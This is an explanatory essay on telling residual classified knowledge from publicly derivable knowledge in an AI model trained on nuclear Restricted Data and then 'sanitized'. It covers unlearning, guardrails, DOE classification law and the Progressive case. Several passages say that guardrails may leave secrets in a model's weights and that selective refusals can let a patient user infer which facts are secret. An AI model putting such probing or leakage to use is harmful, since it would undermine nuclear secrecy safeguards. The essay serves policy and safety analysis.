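# Telling leftover classified knowledge from publicly derivable knowledge in a sanitized nuclear AI model

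## Why a nuclear-trained model raises the question of where its knowledge came from

In the United States, the design of nuclear weapons is secret by law, in a category called Restricted Data. Since 2025, the government's weapons laboratories have run commercial AI models on classified computers, and officials have said they also need models trained on classified data. A model trained on nuclear secrets cannot leave the classified network as it is. If engineers try to remove the secrets and the model still answers nuclear questions well, a reviewer has to find out whether its skill is left over from the secret data or is what any strong model works out from public physics.

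No agency appears to have published a procedure for determining whether a sanitized model's nuclear knowledge is left over from classified training data or could be derived from public sources. A reviewer would have to build one from classification law, machine-learning research and the 1979 court case over *The Progressive*, a magazine whose writer had pieced together a nuclear secret from public sources.

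### Training on a document and reading it

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that hold whatever the model has learned. During training, a program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model assign a probability to every possible next token. The program then moves each weight a very small step in the direction that makes the actual next token more probable. A weight *w* becomes *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token) and η is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this for every token in the collection, often going through the whole collection more than once. The team at Atomic Canyon, which built a model for the nuclear industry, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that it needed a tremendous amount of data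 and had to run through the data many times.

Training on a single report makes tiny changes to billions of the model's weights, on top of the changes from every other text. A weight changed by a secret test report looks the same as one changed by a university textbook, and most weights will have been changed by both. So a reviewer cannot find out where the model got a fact by inspecting its weights.

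A model can also read a document without training on it. An operator puts the document into the model's input together with a question, and the model computes an answer while its weights stay fixed, so it retains nothing once the document is removed. Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three US weapons laboratories, runs a chatbot of this kind for sensitive but unclassified questions. According to Sandia Lab News (2025), the chatbot's learning ended with its initial training, and it does not learn from earlier questions. A model that has only read secrets needs no sanitizing, although its logs and answers need guarding. Training on secrets makes the model itself more like a classified document, but one that nobody can read through and black out line by line.

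The difference also matters among people with clearances, who may see secrets only if their work requires it. A system that fetches documents can check a user's clearance before fetching each one, but once training has put the content into a model's weights, there is no file to withhold. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, told Fortune (2026) that if every analyst's assistant knows all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window."

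### What the laboratories and the Pentagon have done

Most of the government's announced projects have models read data rather than train on it. In 2025 Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network and began running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, on it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) described Venado as a shared machine for researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, and listed the study of plutonium aging among its uses. The announcement describes running the model but doesn't mention training it on the laboratories' data.

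A year later, the work had extended to hardware. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026) writes that scientists used a commercial frontier model to design Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on its way to a target. Brandon Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the nuclear stockpile. The laboratories licensed the model with guardrails configured for national security work and loaded it onto classified computers with no outside connection, so that only the government receives its outputs. This is another example of using a model on classified work rather than training it on classified data. Williams also writes that the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up science with AI, draws on the government's classified datasets, which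 could equally mean that models are trained on the datasets or that they only read them.

The armed forces also run commercial models on classified systems. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, obtained the four agreements behind them, which date from July 2025 and are with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. All four contain an "information sharing" provision for exchanging data in both directions between the company and the department. The provision isn't evidence that anyone trained a model on secrets, but a reviewer would want to know what data was exchanged under it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract terms and had moved about 90 percent of the classified work to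 other vendors by September 2026. A department can change suppliers without much thought for the old model's weights if the model only received its documents as input. If the Pentagon had trained that model on its secrets, someone would have had to decide what to do with the weights.

AI models may one day be trained on classified nuclear data. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, an accredited data center would bring a copy of a model together with the data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see them only in rare cases and with a clearance. Tests on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images would come first. The plan's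 examples of secret data are surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, not weapon designs.

The nearest thing to a nuclear model trained on secrets is Chandler, a prototype that the three weapons laboratories trained together. Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* describes the purpose as building large models for nuclear-deterrence work, which might shorten modernization cycles that now last more than a decade. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes the method, federated learning. Each laboratory trained its own copy of the model on data that stayed on site. Software then collected the three sets of weights, averaged them and sent the average back for another round, so what the training drew from each laboratory's documents was shared with the others. If a weight was 0.40 after training at Sandia, 0.46 at Los Alamos and 0.49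 at Livermore, its value in the shared model would be 0.45.

*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) lists two datasets. One is public research preprints posted since January 2024, about 2 billion tokens. The other is "actual data from three labs", with about 150 million tokens at Sandia in the initial set. The team started mainly from Meta's openly available Llama models, whose training data stopped at December 2023 and so did not include the preprints as posted. The timing results, for models of 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, come from the preprints, which were split among the three laboratories. Carlson describes the Department of Energy data behind the project as proprietary and never calls them classified, so it would be wrong to cite Chandler as a model known to have learned Restricted Data.

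Training a model on classified nuclear data is a realistic prospect. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA office that paid for Chandler, told Sandia Lab News that the agency will "need an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain, AI models" with its classified datasets. The equipment for this training is arriving. In December 2025, a week after the executive order that launched the Genesis Mission, NNSA (2025) asked industry for ideas on classified AI development and on preparing data for training. It then gave Amazon Web Services $10 million for a pilot that would test core AI concepts in a classified cloud, according to a spokesperson cited in FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced the first cloud authorized agency-wide to process Secret/Restricted Data and said it would house the agency's first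 Genesis work.

The plans for the models are less specific. In an April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, the Department of Energy promises frontier reasoning models "tuned" for the department and for NNSA. Tuning normally means further training, but the fact sheet does not name the data. The department also promises a repository in which every model comes with a data card, a short record of what went into it, which would be very useful to a later reviewer. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the Livermore laboratory, notes that the department has described turning old nuclear weapons records into searchable digital files. A model could search those files when answering questions, but they could equally be used to train one.

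### What it means to sanitize a model

A sanitized model is one that was trained on classified data and then treated to remove what it learned from them. The usual treatment, called unlearning, is further training. Engineers ask the model questions about the secret material and adjust its weights until its answers are useless, while also training it on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities. Unlearning differs from a guardrail, which trains the model to refuse a question but may leave the answer in its weights. The surest way to remove the secrets is to discard the model and train a new one without them, but that means paying for training twice, and any legitimate skill the old model gained does not carry over.

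A version fit for release would let laboratories, in Carlson's words, "share the model without sharing the data". Carlson explains that they cannot easily pass their datasets around, yet the knowledge in them is useful. Chandler's builders had exchange between laboratories in mind, but the same wish could extend to sharing with engineers without a clearance, university partners or a company that would like its improved model back. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that if the whole Defense Department uses one model, people could get information above their clearance, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*. A sanitized copy for each level of clearance would be one answer. It is also unsettled who could order a release. OrangeSlices AI's *Before You Can Ask the Question,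 You Have to Own the Data* describes a panel that asked who owns a model when several laboratories' classified data went into it, and found no answer. None of these programs has announced a plan to release a sanitized nuclear model, so the reviewer's case is still hypothetical.

Sandia Lab News says that research will continue into how to ensure that the shared model "will not memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it." That may be a sensible goal for commercial or personal data, where the harm often comes from revealing the exact text, such as a name, an account number or a page of a manuscript. For nuclear secrets, the two parts of the goal are in tension, because the harm comes from revealing the content, however it is worded. A model that never repeats a sentence from a secret report could still reveal its findings in different words, and a search for copied passages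 would not detect the problem.

### Two possible sources for one correct answer

A model trained without classified files still learns a good deal of nuclear physics from textbooks, journals and declassified histories, and a strong model can derive more by combining this material and doing further calculations. A correct answer from a sanitized model therefore does not by itself show where the knowledge came from. A refusal does not show this either, because a guardrail may be blocking an answer the model could otherwise give.

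An invented example from metallurgy helps distinguish the two possibilities. A foundry keeps secret its recipe for the bronze in its bicycle bells. The recipe calls for 21 percent tin, 1.37 percent nickel and the rest copper, with 47 minutes in the furnace before the bell cools in salt water at 11 degrees. In this example, anyone can already read in published work on bronze that bells ring best with 20 to 22 percent tin, that a little nickel helps, probably between 1 and 2 percent, and that half an hour to an hour of heating is about right. Nobody has published anything about cooling bells in salt water.

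Suppose engineers train a model on the foundry's files and sanitize it, and someone then asks it how to make a good bell. An answer of about 21 percent tin, one or two percent nickel and three quarters of an hour in the furnace is very close to the secret recipe, but a well-read metallurgist could have given it too. This is derivable knowledge, meaning what a model of the same ability could reproduce or work out from public sources alone. Public metallurgy does not explain an answer of 1.37 percent nickel and salt water at 11 degrees. That is residual knowledge, which a sanitized model has only because it once trained on the secret data.

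Under that definition, knowledge is residual only if the model would not have it without the secret data. The model may have learned the figure for tin from the foundry's files, but the figure counts as derivable because a model without the files would have arrived at it too. The distinction does not depend on how technical an answer sounds or on whether the fact also appears in a document marked secret.

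Real answers will often fall between the two. Suppose the model says 1.4 percent nickel. That is the secret figure, rounded, but it is also an ordinary guess from the middle of the published range. Or suppose that public papers had discussed ten possible additives, including nickel, and the model named only nickel. Everything in the answer has been published, but the choice may still come from the foundry, and knowing which of ten published ideas works can be worth more than any of the ideas. A very capable model might also have found the right additive by calculation. As models improve, a model that never saw the secret files may be able to work out answers that a weaker one could only have learned from them.

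The more serious mistake a reviewer can make is to treat residual knowledge as derivable, because if the laboratory then releases the weights, anyone can copy them and the copies can't be recalled. The opposite mistake leads the laboratory to withhold or destroy a model that would have given nothing away, and it may have its engineers remove ordinary physics along with the secrets. That is expensive, but the laboratory can correct it later.

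The reviewer starts with the law, because under the "born secret" doctrine, even nuclear information that a model derives from public sources may count as classified. The reviewer then obtains a baseline model that is as similar as possible to the sanitized one but was never trained on the classified data, asks both models the same questions, and traces the suspicious answers one at a time. Next, the reviewer examines cases where harmless public facts combine to reveal a secret, and finally decides whether the sanitized model can leave the classified network.

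## Deciding what counts as secret when the source is public

The legal question alone can settle a case, because proving that the model took a classified answer from library books will not make that answer releasable.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as "all data" on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. The definition doesn't mention who produced the data or what they worked from, so it covers a student's calculation from textbooks just as it covers a report from Los Alamos. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, contrast this with ordinary government secrets, which are open until an official classifies them. A person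 who communicates Restricted Data commits a crime if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. The Attorney General can also ask a court to block a planned disclosure.

This is known as the born-secret doctrine, though the Act does not use that phrase. Read literally, "all data" would cover much of high-school physics. In practice, the scope of the secrecy depends on a regulation, Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

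### How the Energy Department decides

The federal regulation *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (eCFR, 2018) requires officials to presume that new information within the Act's definition is classified until the Director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification rules on it. The Director can classify it only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security", and cannot classify it when in significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

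eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* lists seven criteria for the Director to weigh. (RD is Restricted Data, and the other two are categories split off from it.) Four concern possible harm from publication: exposing American weapons to countermeasures, helping other countries build a bomb, helping terrorists build one, and damaging foreign relations. Two concern possible benefits, one to public debate and the economy, the other to the running of government programs. The remaining criterion, which the department lists first, is whether the information is so widely known, or so "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers", that keeping it classified would make people doubt the whole system. The head of the department's health, safety and security office, rather than the Director, applies the same criteria when the department considers declassifying something.

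The Director first looks at two lists of presumptions. Basic science, civilian power reactors, the general effects of nuclear weapons and the theory of how nuclear materials are made are presumptively unclassified. Detailed weapon designs are presumptively Restricted Data, even for weapons retired long ago. Information about the same subject often falls on both lists. The properties of plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure are on the unclassified list, while material properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are on the Restricted Data list if they are useful mainly for weapons work. For American nuclear tests, a yield range such as "20-150 kilotons" is on the unclassified list. A reviewer therefore has to record how precise a model's answer was as well as its subject. The Director can depart from these presumptions.

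A capable AI model complicates the "widely known or readily apparent" criterion more than any other. The criterion is one of seven considerations, so meeting it does not automatically make information unclassified. The regulation does not define a knowledgeable observer, and whoever drafted it presumably had human experts in mind. If an ordinary commercial model gives the right answer every time someone asks, that is decent evidence that the answer is readily apparent. A right answer is much weaker evidence if it took ten thousand attempts and a weapons physicist had to pick it out. The Director has to judge the cases between those extremes.

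Publication nearly settles the question in one situation. The Director may classify new information in a subject area that the department has already declassified, but not if the information is already widespread in the open literature.

The reviewer does not apply these criteria. Trained officials called derivative classifiers compare a document with classification guides, which list what is secret by topic. If no guide fits, the question goes to the Director, who has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance covers it and, if it needs a new ruling, 90 days to report the result. Until then, everyone must protect the material at least as Secret Restricted Data. A model can produce answers that no guide's author thought of, so a thorough review could send the Director many questions. Anything that might contain Restricted Data also needs the department's review before public release,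 including text copied from a published book. That procedure suits a manuscript of finite length, but the reviewer can submit only a sample of a model's endless possible answers.

The Department of Energy may put an expiry date on the regulation. Its *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May, would have made Part 1045 lapse after five years unless the Secretary of Energy extended it. The department withdrew that rule on July 9 after critical comments, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but an identical proposal was still pending. If Part 1045 lapsed, the criteria and presumptions would lapse too, but the words "all data" would remain because they are in the Act.

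### Secrets that are already in print

Under eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD)*, unauthorized disclosure of information "does not automatically result in its declassification", although the department will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. People with access to Restricted Data who come across it in public must not confirm or add to it. Many of the claims about nuclear weapons on the internet are wrong, so someone who knows the truth would reveal a great deal by pointing to a correct one.

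The Department of Energy's *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014), known as the "no comment" policy, gives detailed instructions. It defines a comment as any activity that would let a person without clearance find the classified information in a public source, or confirm that it is classified or accurate. Employees must not write "this is correct" in the margin of a public article, for example, but reading the article is not a comment. They may also collect open publications on a subject such as uranium centrifuges, as long as they don't select only those containing secrets. They may cite a well-known book if nearly all of it is unclassified and the citation does not lead to the secret part.

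These rules make a model review awkward to document. The obvious record is a list of the model's answers, noting whether each is correct and where the public can find it. For facts that are published but still classified, that list would identify which claims on the open internet are secrets and where to find them. It would have to stay on the classified network even though every item came from a public website. If an outside company supplied the baseline model, the reviewer could not tell its staff which of their model's answers were correct unless they had clearances.

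The bulletin also warns that an employee who answers most questions and says "no comment" only to a few may reveal which facts are secret. The department recommends a reply about the whole subject, such as "We do not comment on this type of information." A guardrail that blocks only the classified facts would create the same problem thousands of times a day, and a patient user could work out which facts are secret from the model's refusals. Refusing the whole subject avoids this, but then engineers lose the ordinary help the model was released to provide.

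### Four kinds of answer

Once the legal rules are clear, the reviewer can sort a model's answers by whether each one is public or could be derived from public sources, and by whether the department has declassified it. Suppose, in the bicycle-bell foundry example, that a law made all data on bell-making secret unless the government declassified it. The government has declassified the range of 20 to 22 percent tin. A former employee has posted the furnace time of 47 minutes online without permission. Nobody has published the best thickness for the rim, but an engineer could calculate it from published measurements of bronze. Nobody has published the use of salt water at 11 degrees, and it can't be calculated.

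| Answer | Bell example | Legal status | What proof of a public source or derivation achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and declassified | 20 to 22 percent tin | Free to release | Confirms the status, if the source is an official release |
| Public but still classified | 47 minutes | Secret | Explains how the model could know it; may support a request to declassify |
| Unpublished but derivable | Rim thickness | Presumed secret until the Director rules | Explains how the model could know it; may show that it is "readily apparent" |
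| Neither published nor derivable | Salt water at 11 degrees | Secret | No such proof exists |

The declassification decision is the useful proof that a public answer has been declassified, and a library copy is not enough. According to the Department of Energy, documents in public archives often carry old secrecy stamps that no longer apply, and documents without a stamp may contain secrets, so the reviewer has to check with the agency that produced them. The decision also covers only the information it specifies, so declassifying a range of 20 to 22 percent tin does not declassify the foundry's exact figure of 21 percent.

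When an answer is public but still classified, finding the public source shows that the model need not have learned the furnace time from the foundry's files, so the answer is no longer good evidence of residual knowledge. Finding the source does not permit the reviewer to release the answer. If the model comes from a weapons laboratory and was trained on the foundry's files, people may also take its answer as confirmation of the 47-minute figure, which was only a rumor when a stranger posted it. The reviewer, like any member of the public, can suggest that the department declassify the figure.

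The hardest case is an unpublished answer that a model could derive, and it will become more common as models improve. The law has treated such answers as secret when people derive them. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory had young physicists try to design a bomb from public sources, and it gave them clearances first because anything they worked out would be secret from the start. By the same logic, a baseline model that has never seen a classified document may produce Restricted Data during the review, so it is safest to run it on the classified network next to the sanitized model.

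If the answer is neither published nor derivable, both the law and the technical evidence indicate that the information is secret and the sanitizing has failed. The regulation forbids classifying information to conceal an administrative error or spare an organization embarrassment, so the laboratory cannot classify the failure to hide it.

A model can therefore pass the technical test and fail the legal one. Suppose a reviewer proves that a sanitized model retains nothing from its secret training but can still calculate the rim thickness. The laboratory cannot release the model on the basis of that proof. It could argue that secrecy protects nothing because any good commercial model can do the same calculation, and it may well be right. But that is an argument for declassification, which only the department can accept.

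### Kenneth Ford's book and the SILEX process

Two cases show what counts as secret when the information does not come straight from a classified file. In the first, a former insider said everything he wrote was already public.

Kenneth Ford joined the hydrogen bomb project in 1950 while he was a physics graduate student. More than sixty years later, he submitted his memoir, *Building the H Bomb*, to the Energy Department for review. According to the National Security Archive's *Electronic Briefing Book No. 507* (2015), Ford said he had removed any secrets and taken all the technical information from public sources, while the reviewers said the book contained Restricted Data. The government had declassified some of his documents at his request. Ford replied to the reviewers that much of the public material came from people who had themselves held clearances for nuclear weapons data. He went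 ahead, and World Scientific published the book in 2015.

The department had asked Ford for substantial cuts, but it did not try to force them or stop the book. The Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* contrasts this restraint with the *Progressive* case, in which the government went to court. According to the article, Ford's scientific judgment deserves great weight, but whether something is Restricted Data "is not a scientific issue." Congress gave that decision to the department, which keeps its authority over the book even if it never acts on it.

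Ford is the nearest human equivalent of a sanitized model. He had once known the secrets, he claimed to be working only from public sources, and nobody could inspect his memory to check. Unlike a model, he could produce the document behind a statement, but that was not enough for the reviewers. His point about cleared authors could also count against him, since a claim becomes more useful to a foreign weapons program when people who know the truth keep repeating it. That may be part of what worried the department, although the public accounts do not explain which passages it objected to or why.

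The other case, which involved no insider, was SILEX (separation of isotopes by laser excitation), a uranium enrichment method that the Australian company Silex Systems developed and licensed to an American enrichment firm. In June 2001 the Energy Department declared parts of it Restricted Data. The information came from private research, but it concerned the production of special nuclear material, one of the Act's three subjects. According to a Federation of American Scientists review of Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data*, a history of nuclear secrecy, the government most recently classified privately generated nuclear information in 2001.

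SILEX also shows that research can become classified as it advances. Under the department's procedures, researchers may work openly on new ways of separating isotopes until a method shows a reasonable prospect of producing useful quantities of nuclear material. By the same reasoning, a model's vague suggestion about enrichment might be unclassified, while a later version with the details worked out might be classified.

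The comparison is limited because Silex's scientists ran experiments, unlike a model answering from textbooks, and because SILEX was a new invention that few outsiders could have called readily apparent. The company also worked with the government and had little reason to fight it. The case shows that the department will classify private nuclear work, but not how a court would view a determined opponent.

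Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information. They must do so in writing, and the department must announce the decision in the Federal Register, though without details. This safeguard does not cover answers from a model that a weapons laboratory trained and runs. Those answers are government information, so the usual officials can decide whether they are classified.

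### Whether the weights themselves could be secret

Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers who work on AI and law, ask whether a model itself could be secret, as well as its answers. They start from the *Progressive* case, where a judge accepted that combining public information could produce Restricted Data. If so, a model that gives bomb-building instructions may be communicating Restricted Data even if it assembled them from public sources. They also suggest that if nuclear information is embedded in a model's weights and the public can extract it, the weights, or perhaps only the ones responsible for that information, may have been born secret when the model was trained. If a company keeps its weights private, they think perhaps only the answers would be secret, because the company can filter what the model tells users.

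Zhang and Henderson also argue that developers could not easily plead ignorance. The judge in the *Progressive* case treated the magazine's "reason to believe" that the information would harm the country as more or less established once the government had shown that the information was dangerous. AI companies have publicly warned that their models might soon help people build nuclear weapons, and a prosecutor could quote those warnings against them. Zhang and Henderson recall John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public sources in 1976 and whose work, they write, the government then classified. They expect more models to reach the same threshold as the models catch up with physics students. Today's strongest models are already far beyond that level.

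The weights of a model trained on Restricted Data can be classified under existing rules. Part 1045 defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals classified information", and a file of weights fits that description if prompting the model reveals a secret. The definition also gives little reason to treat open and private weights differently. A secret report remains classified when it is locked in a safe, and by the same reasoning a guardrail would not make a model's weights unclassified. A laboratory that wants to release a sanitized model has to show that the secrets are gone.

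The theory is much weaker for models that trained only on public text. Being able to derive a fact is different from containing it. With a physics library and a good computer, someone can derive facts about nuclear weapons that nobody has written down, yet nobody classifies the library. If the ability to derive a secret made weights secret, every sufficiently capable model would become Restricted Data, including models whose developers never thought about nuclear weapons. That is hard to reconcile with the presumption that basic science is unclassified. The weights used to produce one fact are also used to produce many others, so limiting the theory to some of the weights doesn't fix it.

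It is also unclear how anyone would know that a model had crossed the line. An expert who trains a model further for a week may extract a good deal of secret information from weights that reveal none to a casual user. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and explain how developers should test for them, which would help. For now, a private company would rely on a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, and it might release its weights long before either official had looked at the model. Zhang and Henderson cite no court or agency that has classified a model's weights on this theory.

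The most fundamental objection is constitutional. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to block publication in advance, and the born-secret doctrine would allow it to do so for ideas that private citizens worked out for themselves. The Federation of American Scientists review calls the power to classify private nuclear information "constitutionally questionable". No higher court has ruled on it, because the government dropped the *Progressive* case before an appeals court could decide. Zhang and Henderson accept that the trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. They also doubt whether restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people can soon use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments might do better to concentrate on later steps toward a weapon.

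These doubts are little help to a laboratory that wants to release its own sanitized model, since the government has no free-speech right against itself and can withhold the weights. They matter more for a private company whose model, trained only on public text, gives the same answer as the laboratory's. The department could classify that answer and risk a court fight, declassify it and allow both models to be released, or object and then do nothing, as it did with Ford's book.

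## The Progressive case: a secret pieced together from public sources

In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, to stop it from publishing an article about the principle of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, the freelance journalist who wrote the article, said he had worked out the principle from public sources. Law students still read the case for its bearing on free speech, but much of the argument was over whether someone who had never seen the secret files could have reached the same answer, a factual question that a model reviewer also faces.

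### How Morland worked it out

Morland had served in the Air Force and had an economics degree, with a few undergraduate courses in science. He had no security clearance. Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace* traces Morland's interest to a 1976 book by Herbert York, a former head of the Livermore laboratory, who wrote that one central technical fact about the hydrogen bomb was still secret and that he would not reveal it. Morland thought such secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons, and he set out to find the missing fact. York's remark gave him an advantage in the search because it told him that a single idea was missing.

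According to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), Morland spent six months studying the Congressional Record, visiting weapons plants and museums, and interviewing Energy Department officials, usually telling them who he was and what he was after. He also tried his ideas out on physicists. DeVolpi and his three co-authors worked at Argonne National Laboratory, which does not design weapons. Morland consulted two of them, but they had no access at the time to secrets about hydrogen bombs, so they could tell him only whether a guess was plausible.

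When the four physicists read his draft in February 1979, they found serious technical errors and ideas that had never occurred to them. They thought any competent physicist who worked on the problem would probably have the same ideas, but they could not tell how closely the article matched a real weapon. If they were right, an idea can be derivable for years before anyone outside the weapons program derives it, because few people have a reason to try.

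The government alleged that Morland had probably seen classified information somewhere. He might also have picked up hints without seeing any, for example if an official laughed at one guess and went quiet at the next. In September 1979 the Justice Department confirmed that it was investigating whether government scientists had leaked secrets to people writing about the hydrogen bomb. A year later it announced that it would prosecute nobody, which leaves open whether Morland received hints. He showed that public documents and conversations with insiders were together enough to work out the secret, but not that the documents alone would have been enough.

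### The government's case and the experts' disagreement

*The Progressive* sent the draft to several reviewers. One, a graduate student, gave his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For years Rathjens had challenged his students to produce a workable hydrogen bomb design, but none had succeeded. He urged the editors not to publish and, when they refused, sent the draft to the Energy Department. The editors then submitted the final version themselves and asked the department to check its accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts for publication. The editors declined, and on March 8 the government sued.

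The case went to Robert Warren, a federal district judge in Milwaukee. According to his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the government's lawyers said that the article contained a core of information that nobody had ever published. They also argued that the government could classify even public information once someone had "synthesized and collated" it into something that would do the country immediate and irreparable harm. This is the broadest form of the born-secret doctrine, and it meant the government did not have to prove that anyone had leaked anything to Morland. The magazine replied that anyone who searched diligently could find the same information, and that other countries either had it already or could get it.

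Both sides filed sworn statements from scientists, who disagreed sharply about how hard the derivation was. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the magazine's selection of excerpts, includes a prediction that physicists would arrive at the article's ideas "not within years, but within hours". In another excerpt, a government expert says that getting from the public literature to the article would take extensive analysis and creativity. Nobody had run an experiment to settle the disagreement.

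The experts were also badly placed to judge. According to one of the statements, people who work with classified information may find it hard to tell what others could deduce without it. A cleared physicist who rereads an encyclopedia entry already knows which sentence matters. Physicists without clearances would have been better judges of what was obvious, but they could not legally read the article. The Justice Department refused to clear three of the defense's outside physicists before the hearing, and two more refused clearances on principle. A model review has the same difficulty, because the people allowed to see the classified answers are the most likely to think those answers follow easily from public physics.

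### Why Judge Warren stopped the article

Warren issued a preliminary injunction, an order that bars publication until a trial can settle the matter. He had read the public sources that both sides submitted, and the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not find in print. He wrote that the public literature suggested a number of possible designs but nowhere correctly described the type that the United States used. A reader of that literature was like someone in the first section's foundry example who has read about ten possible additives but doesn't know that nickel is the one that works.

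Warren also gave weight to Morland's skill. Even where the facts were public, Morland had needed expertise to pick out the relevant ones, ask the right questions and guess well. Warren cited G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Thousands of people saw that photograph, but the bomb's power remained a secret to nearly all of them. Warren concluded that publishing the result of a difficult derivation saves everyone else the trouble of doing it. The example could also have helped the magazine's case, since it shows that someone with enough skill can work out a secret from public material.

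Warren treated derivability largely as a question of time. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, because that takes a large industry and a team of talented scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country move faster by offering "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He recalled that in the late 1930s a French team left something elementary out of its work on nuclear chain reactions, and no other physicist noticed for about a year. Only five countries had hydrogen bombs in 1979, some 26 years after the first American success, and he took this as a sign that the principle was harder to find than the defendants claimed.

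The constitutional part of the ruling depended on what Warren called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly allowing publication might help bring about an irreparable nuclear war, whereas a later court could repair the damage to the magazine's rights if he wrongly stopped it. He compared publishing the article to publishing troop movements in wartime, which the Supreme Court had said in 1931 that a government could prevent. He considered the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to publish in 1971, different partly because they were historical and partly because no specific statute covered them.

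A laboratory deciding whether to release a model's weights faces a similar imbalance, since it can't take them back once they are out. But a reviewer who let the worst outcome decide every case, without estimating its probability, would suppress almost all physics, because almost any of it could contribute in some tiny way to a nuclear war. Soifer, a law professor, had worked on the case for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in the summer of 1979. His *Born Classified, Born Free* compares Warren's standard with a test from the First World War era that allowed punishment of speech for its bad tendency.

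The ACLU had suggested that the court appoint a panel of independent experts to advise on how sensitive the article was. Warren refused, saying that a panel would only add to the opinions he already had on both sides. He instead offered the parties mediation over the deletions by two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge. The parties did not agree, and the injunction took effect.

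Warren had a point about the panel, which would probably have split as the other experts had. A trial derivation would have been more useful. The court could have given capable physicists who had not read the article the public sources and a few months, then compared their work with the passages the government wanted to delete. Rathjens's challenge to his students was an informal version of this, and its result favored the government, but it was a poor test because a few graduate students with other work to do are not much like a government weapons team. Livermore's experiment with young physicists in the 1960s was closer to what the court needed.

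### Two reports on a library shelf

While the injunction was in force, Dimitri Rotow, a college dropout who had volunteered to help the ACLU, found a report on nuclear weapons on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. The government had declassified it by mistake, along with a related report. Soifer writes that both had been available to the public for more than a year. The Energy Department conceded that any "competent scientist" who read one of them would see the essence of the secret in Morland's article. The library removed the reports once officials noticed the mistake, and the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction.

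Warren refused on June 15. In a second opinion, also called *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) followed an appeals court's ruling in an earlier case that classified information is not in the public domain until the government officially discloses it. The rule exists because readers discount rumors but tend to believe an official who is in a position to know. He thought a mistaken declassification was not enough to make the reports public. He could not tell from the evidence about who had used the library whether foreign scientists or agents had copied anything.

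The magazine also presented articles that had appeared elsewhere, including some that newspaper reporters had written because of the case. Warren found them too vague and speculative to count. He saw a clear difference between specifying the essential concepts and mentioning many concepts that might or might not matter. He had also found that the library reports, which were authoritative, were not legally public, so the magazine had almost nothing left to rely on.

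A model reviewer can accept his distinction between naming the right idea and listing many candidates. The library reports, like the foundry's leaked furnace time, would count as public but still classified. If someone had photocopied them and later put the copies online, a baseline model could repeat their contents without access to secret files.

### The letter that ended the case

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. He had run a contest for hydrogen bomb designs based on public sources, to be won by the first design that the Energy Department classified. In August 1979 he wrote a long letter to Senator Charles Percy, setting out what he had deduced and asking why officials had not prosecuted several well-known scientists who he claimed had revealed secrets. The department classified the letter and obtained a court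 order to stop a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing it. On September 16 another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it anyway.

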